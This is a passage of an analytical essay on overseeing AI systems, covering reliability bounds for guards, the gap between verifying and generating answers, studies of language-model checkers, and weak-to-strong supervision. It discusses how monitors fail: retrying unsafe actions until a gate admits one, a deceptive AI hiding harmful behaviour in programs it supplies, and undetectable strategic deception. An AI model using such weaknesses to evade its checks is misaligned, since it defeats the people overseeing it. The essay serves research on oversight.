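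In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and a reason to doubt one estimate may also be a reason to doubt the other. If A fails in testing, assessors may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements, and B's developers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability, C, for causes common to both channels, and suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B, where P_A and P_B are the assessors' average estimates of p_A and p_B in the absence of such causes. In the worked example, this value of C doubles the total to about 2 in 100,000, and no improvement to either channel could bring it below 1 in 100,000.

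A checker that is known to make mistakes also does not lower the bound. If a language-model judge misses 5% of errors, it is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is p_A. The judge may still be useful, but how useful depends on how its errors correlate with those of the model it oversees.

A checker that is usually right has a further weakness when the overseen system can try again after a rejection. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a gate with a 5% chance of admitting any given unsafe action. If a controller keeps proposing different unsafe actions and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. This chance grows more slowly if the gate tends to make the same decision each time. With a gate that never admits an unsafe action, the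 number of tries doesn't matter, and developers can replace the controller without repeating the safety argument.

Few uses of language models need to be as reliable as an aircraft, though. Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can give strong evidence for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. An organisation that can accept one missed error in a thousand could therefore test a complicated checker instead of proving it correct. The tests would have to resemble the real work, including any retries, and somebody would have to know the right answers.

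### Whether a language model can have such a guard

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes how to adapt these methods to agents (language models that act through software tools) as an open question, because agents fail through faulty reasoning and ignored instructions, whereas older systems fail through broken hardware or logic errors. But a guard can stop a dangerous action without identifying why the controller proposed it, provided that people can define the hazard in terms the guard can measure, there is a safe fallback, and users can tolerate needless interventions.

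A guard can work exactly as designed and still do harm if its designers misstated the hazard. In 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly. One of its monitors treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor had not failed. A proof that it met its specification would not have helped, because the specification was wrong.

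Fallbacks are often easier to arrange for a language model than for an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-flight. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a fallback in which the system takes no action, gives a short explanation and passes the case to a person. That works for a payment or a database change, but it is not safe when someone asks about chest pain at night and gets no answer.

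Needless interventions matter because people switch off safety systems that annoy them. The US Air Force has a system that takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists its requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. FAA VAIL Project's *gcas introduction* explains that preventing collisions comes last because pilots turn off a system that constantly interferes, and then it protects nobody. Even with this ranking, the system saved seven aircraft and eight lives from 2014 to 2018, according to a 2019 Air Force thesis by Gahan.

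Designers can also go too far in suppressing false alarms. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the cockpit warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby, who suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. This would have revealed the problem earlier and probably caused few false alarms.

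Some jobs for language models meet all three conditions. Suppose a shop lets a model handle complaints and issue refunds. The hazard is that it pays out more than the customer spent, or pays someone else. A guard can compare each refund with the shop's record of the order and block it if the total would exceed the price or the money would go to a different card. The fallback is to hold the payment for a clerk, and a needless hold delays the customer's refund by a day. The guard needs only a few lines of arithmetic, but it must keep a running total, or the model could split a large refund into small ones. The model must also have no other route to the payment system. The guard limits what the shop can lose on each order, but it cannot check whether a customer deserves the refund, so someone who lies about a broken kettle may still get the money back.

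Rewriting text for the public does not meet the conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a guard on a language model that someone asks to rewrite a passage. The person may be a non-native speaker improving their own work or a student disguising someone else's. The hazard is plagiarism, which the guard can't measure because the request and the text may be identical in both cases. If the guard allows 90% of the honest requests, it will also allow 90% of the dishonest ones that look the same. The fallback of refusing whenever there is doubt would also cause harm, because it would turn away many honest users.

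A broader or more capable checker would have the same trouble unless it also had more information. Wan and colleagues prove more generally that a gate cannot be both reliable and useful if it must treat two situations differently but cannot tell them apart. Engineers can make oversight easier by narrowing the job of the overseen system, which can supply the missing information. Bloomfield and Rushby note that Khanmigo, a teaching assistant built on a language model, has mechanisms to detect this kind of abuse. Its developers at least know that they are building for education. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could run on its own track, where it would not need sophisticated AI to perceive traffic.

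### Asking a powerful AI for simple programs

So far people have had to design the simple part themselves. A 2022 series of posts on the forum LessWrong proposes having a powerful AI design it. The opening post, *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, imagines a superintelligent AI that may only be pretending to help. Its developers keep it isolated and ask it for narrow programs that people can check. They use those programs rather than acting directly on the AI's answers.

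The series calls them "specialized transparent verifiable programs", or STVs. "Specialized" means that a program handles a limited range of questions, "transparent" that people can understand how it works, and "verifiable" that they can confirm what it does through proofs, tests or comparison with real data. For example, the developers would ask the AI for a program that finds good chess moves, rather than for a single move, and then read and test the program. An STV doesn't have to be a checker, although some could check other programs.

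A deceptive AI might hide harmful behaviour in such a program. One suggested defence is to look for ways to make the program more general. A calculator with special circuitry for 237 + 418 would be suspicious, because ordinary addition already covers that case. The developers could also have different AI systems write the same module and compare the results. A reader's comment on a related post, *Some comments regarding first uses of AGI outside of the digital realm*, describes a similar plan in which the opaque AI never acts on the world and people use only programs simple enough to validate. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark similarly proposes letting neural networks learn useful algorithms and then extracting those algorithms, without deploying the networks.

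One commenter on the opening post objects that a proof is only as useful as its specification. Finding the right specification is already one of the hardest parts of formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving software correct), and the commenter thinks delegating that task to an unfriendly AI would be even harder.

AI systems have trouble writing formal specifications even when nobody suspects them of deception. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked models to turn 581 plain-English programming problems into formal specifications. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8%, and the other leading models on 51.1% to 57.8%. The models often failed on problems for which they could write correct code. Newer models may well do better.

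For example, a program might have to find the first place where 20 appears in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. If the specification says only that the chosen place must contain 20, a program that wrongly picks the last 20 will still pass with a valid proof.

Agarwal and colleagues could detect such failures because they had tests from a programming competition, including inputs that human competitors had designed to break faulty solutions. When they asked a language model to judge the specifications, it missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught. Someone who asks an AI for a new kind of program will usually have no such tests. Asking for many specifications and taking the most common one is not a safe substitute either. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a case in which this method selected a wrong specification, because 8 of 30 attempts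 contained the same error and only 5 were right.

The objection matters less when people can recognise success without a complete specification. For example, they can play a chess program against other programs and count the wins. But the LessWrong series also discusses programs that predict human behaviour, and no short specification defines a correct prediction. People would again have to rely on tests, comparing the predictions with what humans do.

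## Whether checking is easier than producing

People who couldn't write a chess program can still tell whether it wins its games. Many hopes for AI oversight depend on the idea that judging a piece of work takes less ability than producing it. If that is true, people and weaker machines can check systems more capable than themselves. It doesn't follow that an overseer can also be narrower, because a checker that needs less ability may still have to cover as many subjects. Almost all the evidence on checking concerns ability rather than breadth.

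### Measuring the gap

The *generation–verification gap* is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, define it for simple facts, such as the capital of France. The generation score is the average probability that the model gives the right answer when someone asks for it. For the verification score, someone proposes an answer and the model accepts or rejects it. If α (alpha) is the share of proposals that are wrong, then:

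verification score = (1 − α) × share of correct answers accepted + α × share of wrong answers rejected

The share of wrong answers rejected is the detection rate, and the share of correct answers accepted is 100% minus the false alarm rate. A model that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones can still score well by always giving the likelier verdict, so Davidson and colleagues subtract the larger of α and 1 − α from the score.

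Their results for GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model, show why the correction matters. When they asked it for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If half the proposals are wrong, its verification score is 84%, 34 points better than guessing. If only 10% are wrong, its score is 80.8%, while accepting every proposal would score 90%. So the same model can be a useful check on a source that is often wrong but worse than no check on one that rarely is, at least if a false alarm does as much harm as a missed error.

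A model can also judge its own answers. In that case α is the share of questions the model gets wrong, and Davidson and colleagues define the gap as the verification score minus the generation score. This gap can be misleading because it isn't corrected for guessing. A model that answers 30% of questions correctly and then rejects all its answers has a verification score of 70% and a gap of 40 points, even though its verdicts don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

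Davidson and colleagues sort these gaps into three kinds. A *factual* gap is like the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. They suggest that language models have such gaps partly because a verdict takes one word, while an answer takes several and any of them can be wrong. A *computational* gap appears when a solution takes a long search to find but little work to test, as with a sudoku. An *aesthetic* gap lets people admire Shakespeare without being able to write like him, and is the hardest to measure because there is no agreed right answer. Someone checking a legal brief may meet all three when they recognise a case name, test a calculation of damages and judge whether the opening is persuasive.

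### What P versus NP has to do with it

People who believe that checking is easier often cite the question of whether P equals NP. A problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is evidence for it that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One such problem is deciding whether a map of towns and roads has a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every town exactly once and returns to the start. It is easy to check a proposed route by following it, but nobody knows a fast method that finds one on every map that has one.

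Every problem that can be solved quickly (the class P) also has answers that can be checked quickly (the class NP). Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no quick solution, but as of December 2026 nobody had proved it. Davidson and colleagues write that for many problems producing a solution is "provably harder" than checking one, but for problems like the Hamiltonian cycle that is still a conjecture.

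Even a proof that P and NP differ would reveal little about oversight. Computer scientists define NP as the class of problems whose answers are easy to check, so the proof would show that some of these problems are hard to solve. It would not show how many of the jobs people give to AI systems are easy to check.

The easy check also works in only one direction. A route proves that a map has a Hamiltonian cycle, but there may be no short proof that a map has none. Many safety questions are closer to proving that something is absent. One security hole proves that a program is unsafe, but there may be no comparably short evidence that it has no holes.

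Other results in computing do favour checking. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, shows that finding true statements about how a program behaves is harder than checking statements that someone else proposes. But here too the checker receives a precise statement to test.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, denies that checking is generally easier than producing. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints one word and ends will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

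Checking is harder than producing in this example because the question has many right answers. The producer can choose an easy one, but the checker must be able to judge any answer it is given. When a question has only one right answer, checking cannot be much harder than producing, because the checker can solve the problem itself and compare the results.

An obvious reply is that the checker can refuse anything it cannot verify. Someone who asks for a program that stops, and can't tell whether the one they receive does, can ask for a simpler program or a proof. Evidence from the supplier can make a hard check easy. Suppose the task is to produce a number that is the product of exactly two primes. The supplier can multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but a checker who sees only 8,633 has to search for the factors, and for numbers thousands of digits long that search is infeasible by any known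 method. If the supplier must also provide the two primes, the checker only has to multiply them and test that each is prime, which computers do quickly.

Refusing whatever is unclear raises the false alarm rate. This is acceptable only if the overseen system can do the job in a way that people can check, or if people can manage without the output. Refusal also relies on the checker recognizing when it is confused, but a system trying to deceive its overseer would send a program that looked obviously fine.

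Defenders of easy checking answer that a second AI can look for the trick and point it out. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but confirming one is usually much easier once somebody has shown where it is. That is a good reason to have AI systems criticise each other's work, but the overseer still won't know when to stop looking, because confirming some holes doesn't show that there are no others.

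Wentworth (2024) makes the argument more concrete in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which contrasts his views with those of Paul Christiano, a researcher who hopes that people can hand much of the work of making AI safe to AI systems. Wentworth says that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, he would find that it was bad in ways he had not noticed when he bought it. Since buyers don't notice the flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects the same when people delegate safety research to AI, because they won't know what to look for.

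Several commenters on Wentworth's post think he is attacking the wrong claim. One points out that verification can be easier than generation and still be hard. A refrigerator may have flaws its owner never finds, but this counts against the claim only if finding them would be harder than building a better refrigerator from scratch. Another says he can tell that a water bottle doesn't leak, though he has no idea how to make one.

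Both sides can be right because they are talking about different properties. It is easy to test whether a bottle leaks, but hard to test whether its plastic is harmful over twenty years. Comparing the difficulty of checking and producing helps someone decide whether delegation saves work. Safety, however, depends on how many of the important errors the checker catches, and a checker that is far better at judging bridges than at designing them may still approve a dangerous one.

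Wentworth also claims that most real problems lie outside NP. His example is choosing the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values, for which he could not write down a test. A commenter replies that this is not a computational problem until somebody defines what counts as the best refrigerator. That seems right, and it means the difficulty is in specifying the problem, which more computing power would not fix.

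In the discussion, Wentworth also says he thinks a few such cases are enough to cause disaster, because if people's survival depends on even one property of an AI system that they cannot verify, such as whether it is deceiving them strategically, verifying everything else will not save them. Another participant is more hopeful, arguing that developers can detect some kinds of deception and, if they find them, change the training method or stop. This helps if the detectable kinds tend to appear along with the others. If training removes only the kinds that developers can detect, it may leave the others in place.

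### Checks and training

AI developers also care about easy checks because they use them to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that scored well, so developers need a way to score answers. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes *verifier's law*: how easy it is to train AI for a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

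Wei does not think every task has these properties. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

As evidence, Wei notes that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to check, and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without most of the five properties would struggle to become popular. Researchers have therefore run far fewer tests on tasks that are hard to check, and slow progress on them would be less visible. The word "proportional" is also loose, since he gives no unit for measuring either quantity.

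If the law is even roughly right, models will improve fastest where checks are good, and more of their remaining mistakes will be in work that is hard for overseers to check. One of Wei's own examples of an easy check could miss such mistakes. He writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working. A layperson can see whether photos load, but not whether a stranger can read private messages. Training a model only on the layperson's verdict would not reward it for securing the messages.

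Wei also describes how people can make checking easier by preparing for it. Anyone can mark a mathematics competition with an answer key, and a computer can mark a program in seconds if it has thorough test cases. Checking becomes easier because somebody did work beforehand, not because the checker became more capable, and the check is only as reliable as the key or the tests.

A checker can also learn to judge answers that it never learns to produce. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an *implicit reward model*, a language model that scores an answer by how much more likely it has become to write that answer since training began. The result is surprising because raising a correct answer's score means raising the model's chance of writing it, so learning to judge might seem to require learning to produce.

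It doesn't, because the score depends on a ratio. Write π for the trained model's probability of producing an answer, π₀ for its probability before training, and β for a fixed scale. The score is:

score = β × ln(π / π₀)

Razin and colleagues show that the model can score every correct answer higher than every wrong one by at least a margin δ while its chance of producing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ is twice β, the factor is about 7.4. A model that began with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a correct answer could then rank every correct answer above every wrong one and still have less than a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of producing a correct one.

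To test whether checking is easier than producing, researchers trained a small model, Pythia-1B, to tell Hamiltonian cycles from other orderings of a graph's points. On new graphs, it ranked a true cycle above a false one 99.3% of the time. When asked to produce cycles, it got none right, even for the graphs it had trained on.

So a checker doesn't have to be able to do the job itself, but that doesn't mean being unable to do it helps, as with Yeomans's air traffic controller. The Hamiltonian cycle is also a very favourable case, because a few lines of ordinary code can check a proposed cycle perfectly.

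### Facts that models recognise but cannot recall

To see where factual gaps come from, Davidson and colleagues taught models 150 invented facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a made-up disease. They wrote ten sentences stating each fact and trained eight open models, from 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, on those sentences alone. As training went on, they asked each model to state the facts and to judge proposed versions of them.

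In every model tested, verification improved before generation. For a time, a model could verify facts with well above chance accuracy but almost never produce them. This gap usually closed with more training, though in one of the smallest models it lasted to the end. After further training on unrelated facts, generation collapsed while verification declined slowly and levelled off, so the models could still verify some facts they could no longer reliably produce.

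The next experiment was less encouraging. The researchers changed the answer in every training sentence, as if doctors had found a different cure, and continued training. The models soon gave the new answer when asked for it, but when asked to judge answers, they still accepted the old one as well as the new. Nothing in the training data indicated that the old answer was now wrong. Real changes are usually reported this way too. Articles name the new prime minister without adding that the previous one no longer holds the post.

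A checker with more recent training than the system it oversees may be able to recite the current version of a rule and still let last year's version pass. This is a serious fault in an overseer, because a system that learned last year's rule is likely to state it. Asking the checker for its own answer and comparing the two would catch the mistake, so here producing an answer is a safer way to check than judging one.

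Davidson and colleagues found signs of this in leading models. They asked the models whether a given song had held a given place in the American singles chart in a given week. GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held that place a week earlier or later. Telling the models to reason for longer did not close the gap between judging and producing, and it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

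The gap also depends on how much people have written about a subject. In tests on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, the models could neither state nor judge the least documented facts. They could judge but not state facts with somewhat more coverage, and could do both with the best documented ones. The gap therefore helps a checker only with facts in the middle range of coverage.

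### Reasoning, and errors that are hard to see

Recognising a fact takes one step, but a chain of reasoning can go wrong at many. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and checkers on 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. A checker received a problem and a proposed solution, but not the right answer, then wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict.

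Stronger solvers' mistakes were much harder to detect. In mathematics, a checker built on Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern held in all three subject areas and for nearly every checker. Zhou and colleagues compared solvers only on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so the difference isn't explained by strong solvers failing only on the hardest problems. Weak solvers' solutions tended to contain contradictions or obvious slips, whereas strong solvers made a mistake early and then reasoned from it consistently, so the result looked sound.

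The effect is large enough to cancel out an improvement in the solver. Suppose a weak solver gets half of its answers wrong and a strong one gets a fifth wrong. At those detection rates, far fewer errors would be flagged for the strong solver, but 16.6% of its answers would still be wrong and unflagged, compared with 16% of the weak solver's.

Problem difficulty mostly affected false alarms. Checkers accepted correct solutions to easy problems but often rejected correct solutions to hard ones. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how well they detected errors. The checkers' written reasoning shows that they often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, which led them to reject correct solutions when they had made a mistake of their own. Among the hard problems, 39.1% of the false alarms involved a mistake of this kind. A checker that works this way is doing the same job as the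 solver, so it gains little from the supposed ease of checking.

That helps explain why checkers that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them. The correlation was strongest, above 0.9, on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics, the checkers' balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing scores 50%. On hard problems in the other two areas, more capable checkers did no better than less capable ones. On easy problems, greater ability improved checking mainly among checkers that could already solve about 90% of the problems.

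Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B nearly matched GPT-4o, a much stronger model, as a checker when the problems were very easy or very hard, and also when the solver was strong. The two were close because neither helped much. Filtering answers through either one raised accuracy by at most ten percentage points. Anyone relying on a checker for safety in these cases would want something better than both.

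### Hard2Verify

The models in that study were no longer the strongest when it appeared. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested checkers on the work of three leading models of that year: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models wrote solutions to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the problems required a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading 200 of the solutions step by step. They marked 780 of the 1,860 steps wrong, counting any step that contained a mistake, lacked proper support or depended on an earlier mistake.

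GPT-5 was the best of 29 checkers, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on individual steps, compared with 83.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Weak checkers approved nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B had a balanced accuracy of 54.3%, and its published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps but rejected only about 10% of wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected about 44% of wrong steps.

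A typical miss was an incomplete argument rather than a false one. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about a polynomial but proved it for only one value. The human graders noticed the gap, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open checkers, accepted the step.

Pandit and colleagues also directly compared checking with solving by having the three leading models grade their own solutions. On all but a few problems, the models graded a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that checkers may not need to be as powerful as the models they check.

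The comparison favors checking more than it appears to. Tossing a coin for each step would grade half of them correctly on average, which is higher than the share of steps written correctly in any solution where most are wrong. The strict marking also helps the checker. A mistake in the third step can make every step that depends on it wrong, which lowers the share written correctly, while a checker that spots the mistake can mark those later steps wrong without finding another. When the task was to identify the first wrong step, GPT-5's balanced accuracy dropped to 70.6%.

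A second reason for caution is that the models' ranking as checkers roughly matched their ability at mathematics. Pandit and colleagues suggest that some ability to solve such problems may be necessary for checking them. This fits with their hopeful result if a checker can be somewhat weaker than the solver but not much weaker. Experiments on training strong models with weak supervision address more directly how much weaker it can be.

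GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both detected the fewest mistakes in solutions by Gemini. Gemini may be bad at detecting its own errors, but GPT-5 also detected fewer of Gemini's mistakes than of its own, so the result may be at least partly because Gemini's mistakes were subtle. All three checkers detected Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes most often, which matches what Zhou and colleagues found about weaker solvers.

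### More checking by the same model

If one verdict from a model is unreliable, its developers can ask for many and combine them. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much this helps when a model judges its own work. Two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, made 128 attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems, programming tasks and puzzles. Each model then scored its own attempts repeatedly and submitted the one with the highest average score.

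An ideal judge would succeed whenever at least one of the 128 attempts was right. With the best scoring method the researchers found, the models fell an average of 14.3 percentage points short of this, and further scoring did not help. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, stopped about 9 points short when it chose among eight attempts at command-line tasks.

Some of a judge's errors are random and some are systematic, and repetition removes only the random ones. Take one correct attempt and one incorrect attempt, and let p be the probability that the judge scores the incorrect one at least as high. Buvanesh and colleagues split this probability into two parts:

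p = p² + p(1 − p)

The p(1 − p) term is the variance, which measures how inconsistently the judge ranks the pair, and the p² term is the squared bias. Averaging many scores makes even a slight preference reliable, so p falls towards 0 if the judge prefers the correct attempt and rises towards 1 if it prefers the incorrect one. The variance vanishes in both cases, but in the second the judge is consistently wrong. After 20 rounds of scoring, bias accounted for 66% to 87% of the ranking error, depending on the model and the type of problem. The researchers estimate that this share would reach 91% to 99% with unlimited scoring.

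Pandit and colleagues found a similar result in *Hard2Verify*. A majority vote over up to 16 verdicts that GPT-OSS-20B gave after brief reasoning was hardly better than one such verdict. Letting the model reason for longer before a single verdict helped a great deal.

Showing the judge several attempts together also reduced the bias. In one algebra problem, GPT-OSS-20B assumed that three numbers were all greater than 1, although the problem said only that they were positive, and so answered 576 instead of 1/576. When it scored one of these wrong solutions alone, it gave full marks 19 times out of 20. When it scored the same solution in random groups of four, it gave a 1 or a 2 out of 10 in 17 of 20 trials. In one quoted example, a different answer in the group led the model to question the assumption.

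Replacing Qwen3.5-4B with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge of Qwen's work also helped, raising the share of programming tasks on which the chosen attempt was right from 57.0% to 71.6%. GPT-OSS-20B is also more capable, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from its being a different model. A comparison with Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, separates the two effects better. On the programming tasks, Gemma had almost the same bias as Qwen judging itself, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, and Gemma was right on slightly more than half of those. Two judges of similar quality can therefore make partly different mistakes.

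### Less ability, not fewer subjects

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers compared a model's ability to judge answers with some model's ability to produce them on the same questions. They varied how capable the checkers were, but rarely how many subjects the checkers covered. A gap between the two abilities in these experiments may allow an overseer to be weaker than the system it checks, but it gives no reason to make the overseer narrower.

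Suppose a general model answers questions about medicine, tax and plumbing. If checking is easier than producing, a weaker model may be able to judge all three kinds of answer, but it has to know something about each subject. A checker that knows only tax cannot check the other answers, and its ignorance of medicine and plumbing does not make it better at checking tax. Zhou and colleagues found that many of their checkers worked by solving the problem again. An overseer that works this way has to be able to solve problems itself in every subject it oversees, whether it is one broad model or several narrow ones that developers combine.

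A citation lookup can catch errors in legal briefs without any knowledge of law, but checking citations is an easier task than drafting a brief. The lookup's success is therefore not evidence of a generation–verification gap, which would mean that a checker could judge a whole brief more reliably than it could write one.

*Hard2Verify* includes some narrow checkers, namely *process reward models* trained to score the steps of mathematical solutions. The largest, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, had a balanced accuracy of 55.8% on individual steps, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model of the same size and generation, had 56.0%. The specialised model was better at finding the first mistake, scoring 41.8% against 26.5%. GPT-5, which covers far more subjects than either and is also far better at mathematics, scored 86.5% on individual steps and 70.6% on finding the first mistake.

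## How well a weaker but equally broad supervisor does

Even if models judge answers somewhat better than they produce them, a supervisor could be so much weaker than the system it oversees that its judgements are useless. Researchers usually test this by having a small general language model supervise a larger one. Both models work on the same tasks, so these experiments, like most experiments on checking, test the effect of using a weaker supervisor, not a narrower one.

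### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

The standard experiment comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know what would happen if people had to train AI systems whose work they could not assess. A small model took the place of the people, and a large one took the place of the future system. For each task, the researchers did three things:

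1. They trained the small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. They had the supervisor label new examples, mistakes included, and trained the large model on those labels. This is the student.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, roughly the best they could hope for from the student.

The *performance gap recovered* measures how far the student gets from the supervisor's accuracy towards the ceiling:

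performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak-to-strong" is the student's accuracy and "weak" is the supervisor's. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, for a score of 0.6. A score of 0 means the student only matched its supervisor, and a score of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

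The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. The student beat its supervisor in almost every pairing, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, on topics such as ethics and common sense, students recovered more than 0.2 of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 0.5. On chess puzzles, the figure was near 0 for the weakest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when the two models were close in size. Students did worst at predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, usually recovering about 0.1. That task is the closest to real oversight, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

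A student can beat its supervisor because it has already learned much from its initial training, and the supervisor's labels mainly indicate which task to perform. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though the gap in ability between them and the supervisor was greater. But when that gap was large, a student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's errors.

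Burns and colleagues reduced this copying by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It didn't help in every setting, and it sometimes lowered performance when the two models were close in size. For chess, a chain of intermediate models worked better, each labelling examples for the next larger one.

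Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the experiment's results may be too optimistic. Future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than these students copied a small model's mistakes. The students were also trained on a great deal of human writing about tasks like these, but nobody will have written down the answers to problems that only a superhuman system can solve.

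### A supervisor that trains well can check badly

In these experiments, the supervisor labels training examples and never sees the student's answers. An overseer that accepts or rejects outputs has a different job, and success at labeling can imply failure at judging outputs.

In the earlier example, the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student 72%. If each question has two possible answers and the models agree on 76 out of every 100, the student alone is right on 18 of the other 24 and the supervisor alone is right on 6. A supervisor that flags every answer it disagrees with then catches 6 of the student's 28 errors, a detection rate of 21%. It also flags 18 of the 72 correct answers, a false alarm rate of 25%, so a correct answer is slightly more likely to be flagged than a wrong one.

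The exact figures depend on how often the models agree, but on two-answer questions, whenever the student is more accurate than its supervisor, most of the supervisor's objections will be wrong. So a high score for the performance gap recovered shows that weak labels can train a good student, but it doesn't show that the weak model can tell when that student is mistaken.

### Which mistakes the student inherits

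Later work has asked why some weak supervisors teach better than others of the same accuracy. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show mathematically that what matters is which of the supervisor's errors the student can learn. They study linear learners, simple models whose predictions depend linearly on the labels used to train them. In the basic case, the supervisor's squared error divides into a part that the student can represent, and therefore inherits, and a part that it can't represent, and therefore filters out. The student also has a floor, the error it would make even with correct labels. This gives:

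supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = floor + inherited part

Suppose the supervisor's error is 5, made up of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1, and the student's error can't fall below 2. The student's error is 2 + 1 = 3 if it filters out the larger part and 2 + 4 = 6 if it filters out the smaller, so it does better than its supervisor only in the first case. The supervisor's accuracy is the same in both cases, so anyone choosing between supervisors by accuracy alone could choose badly.

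Li and Cai also prove that developers can't always make the choice from unlabelled examples alone, however many they have. They construct two situations that look identical to the developers, yet a supervisor that helps the student in one harms it in the other. A limited number of correct labels resolves the ambiguity. Large language models are not linear learners, so the formulas don't apply to them directly. The result is still consistent with the finding by Goel and colleagues that similar models supervise each other less well.

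Burns and colleagues mostly tested tasks with a short list of possible answers. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested reinforcement learning on reasoning problems under three kinds of weak supervision: too few examples, rewards that were sometimes wrong, and substitute rewards that needed no correct answers. Some models improved steadily, on other problems as well as in training. Others quickly reached high training scores but had only memorised. Training on written-out reasoning beforehand made the difference. With that and further training on relevant text, Llama3.2-3B-Base learned under all three kinds of supervision; without them, it failed under all three. So whether weak supervision works depends partly on how developers have prepared the student, and can't be judged by measuring the supervisor alone.

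### AI agents as weak-to-strong researchers

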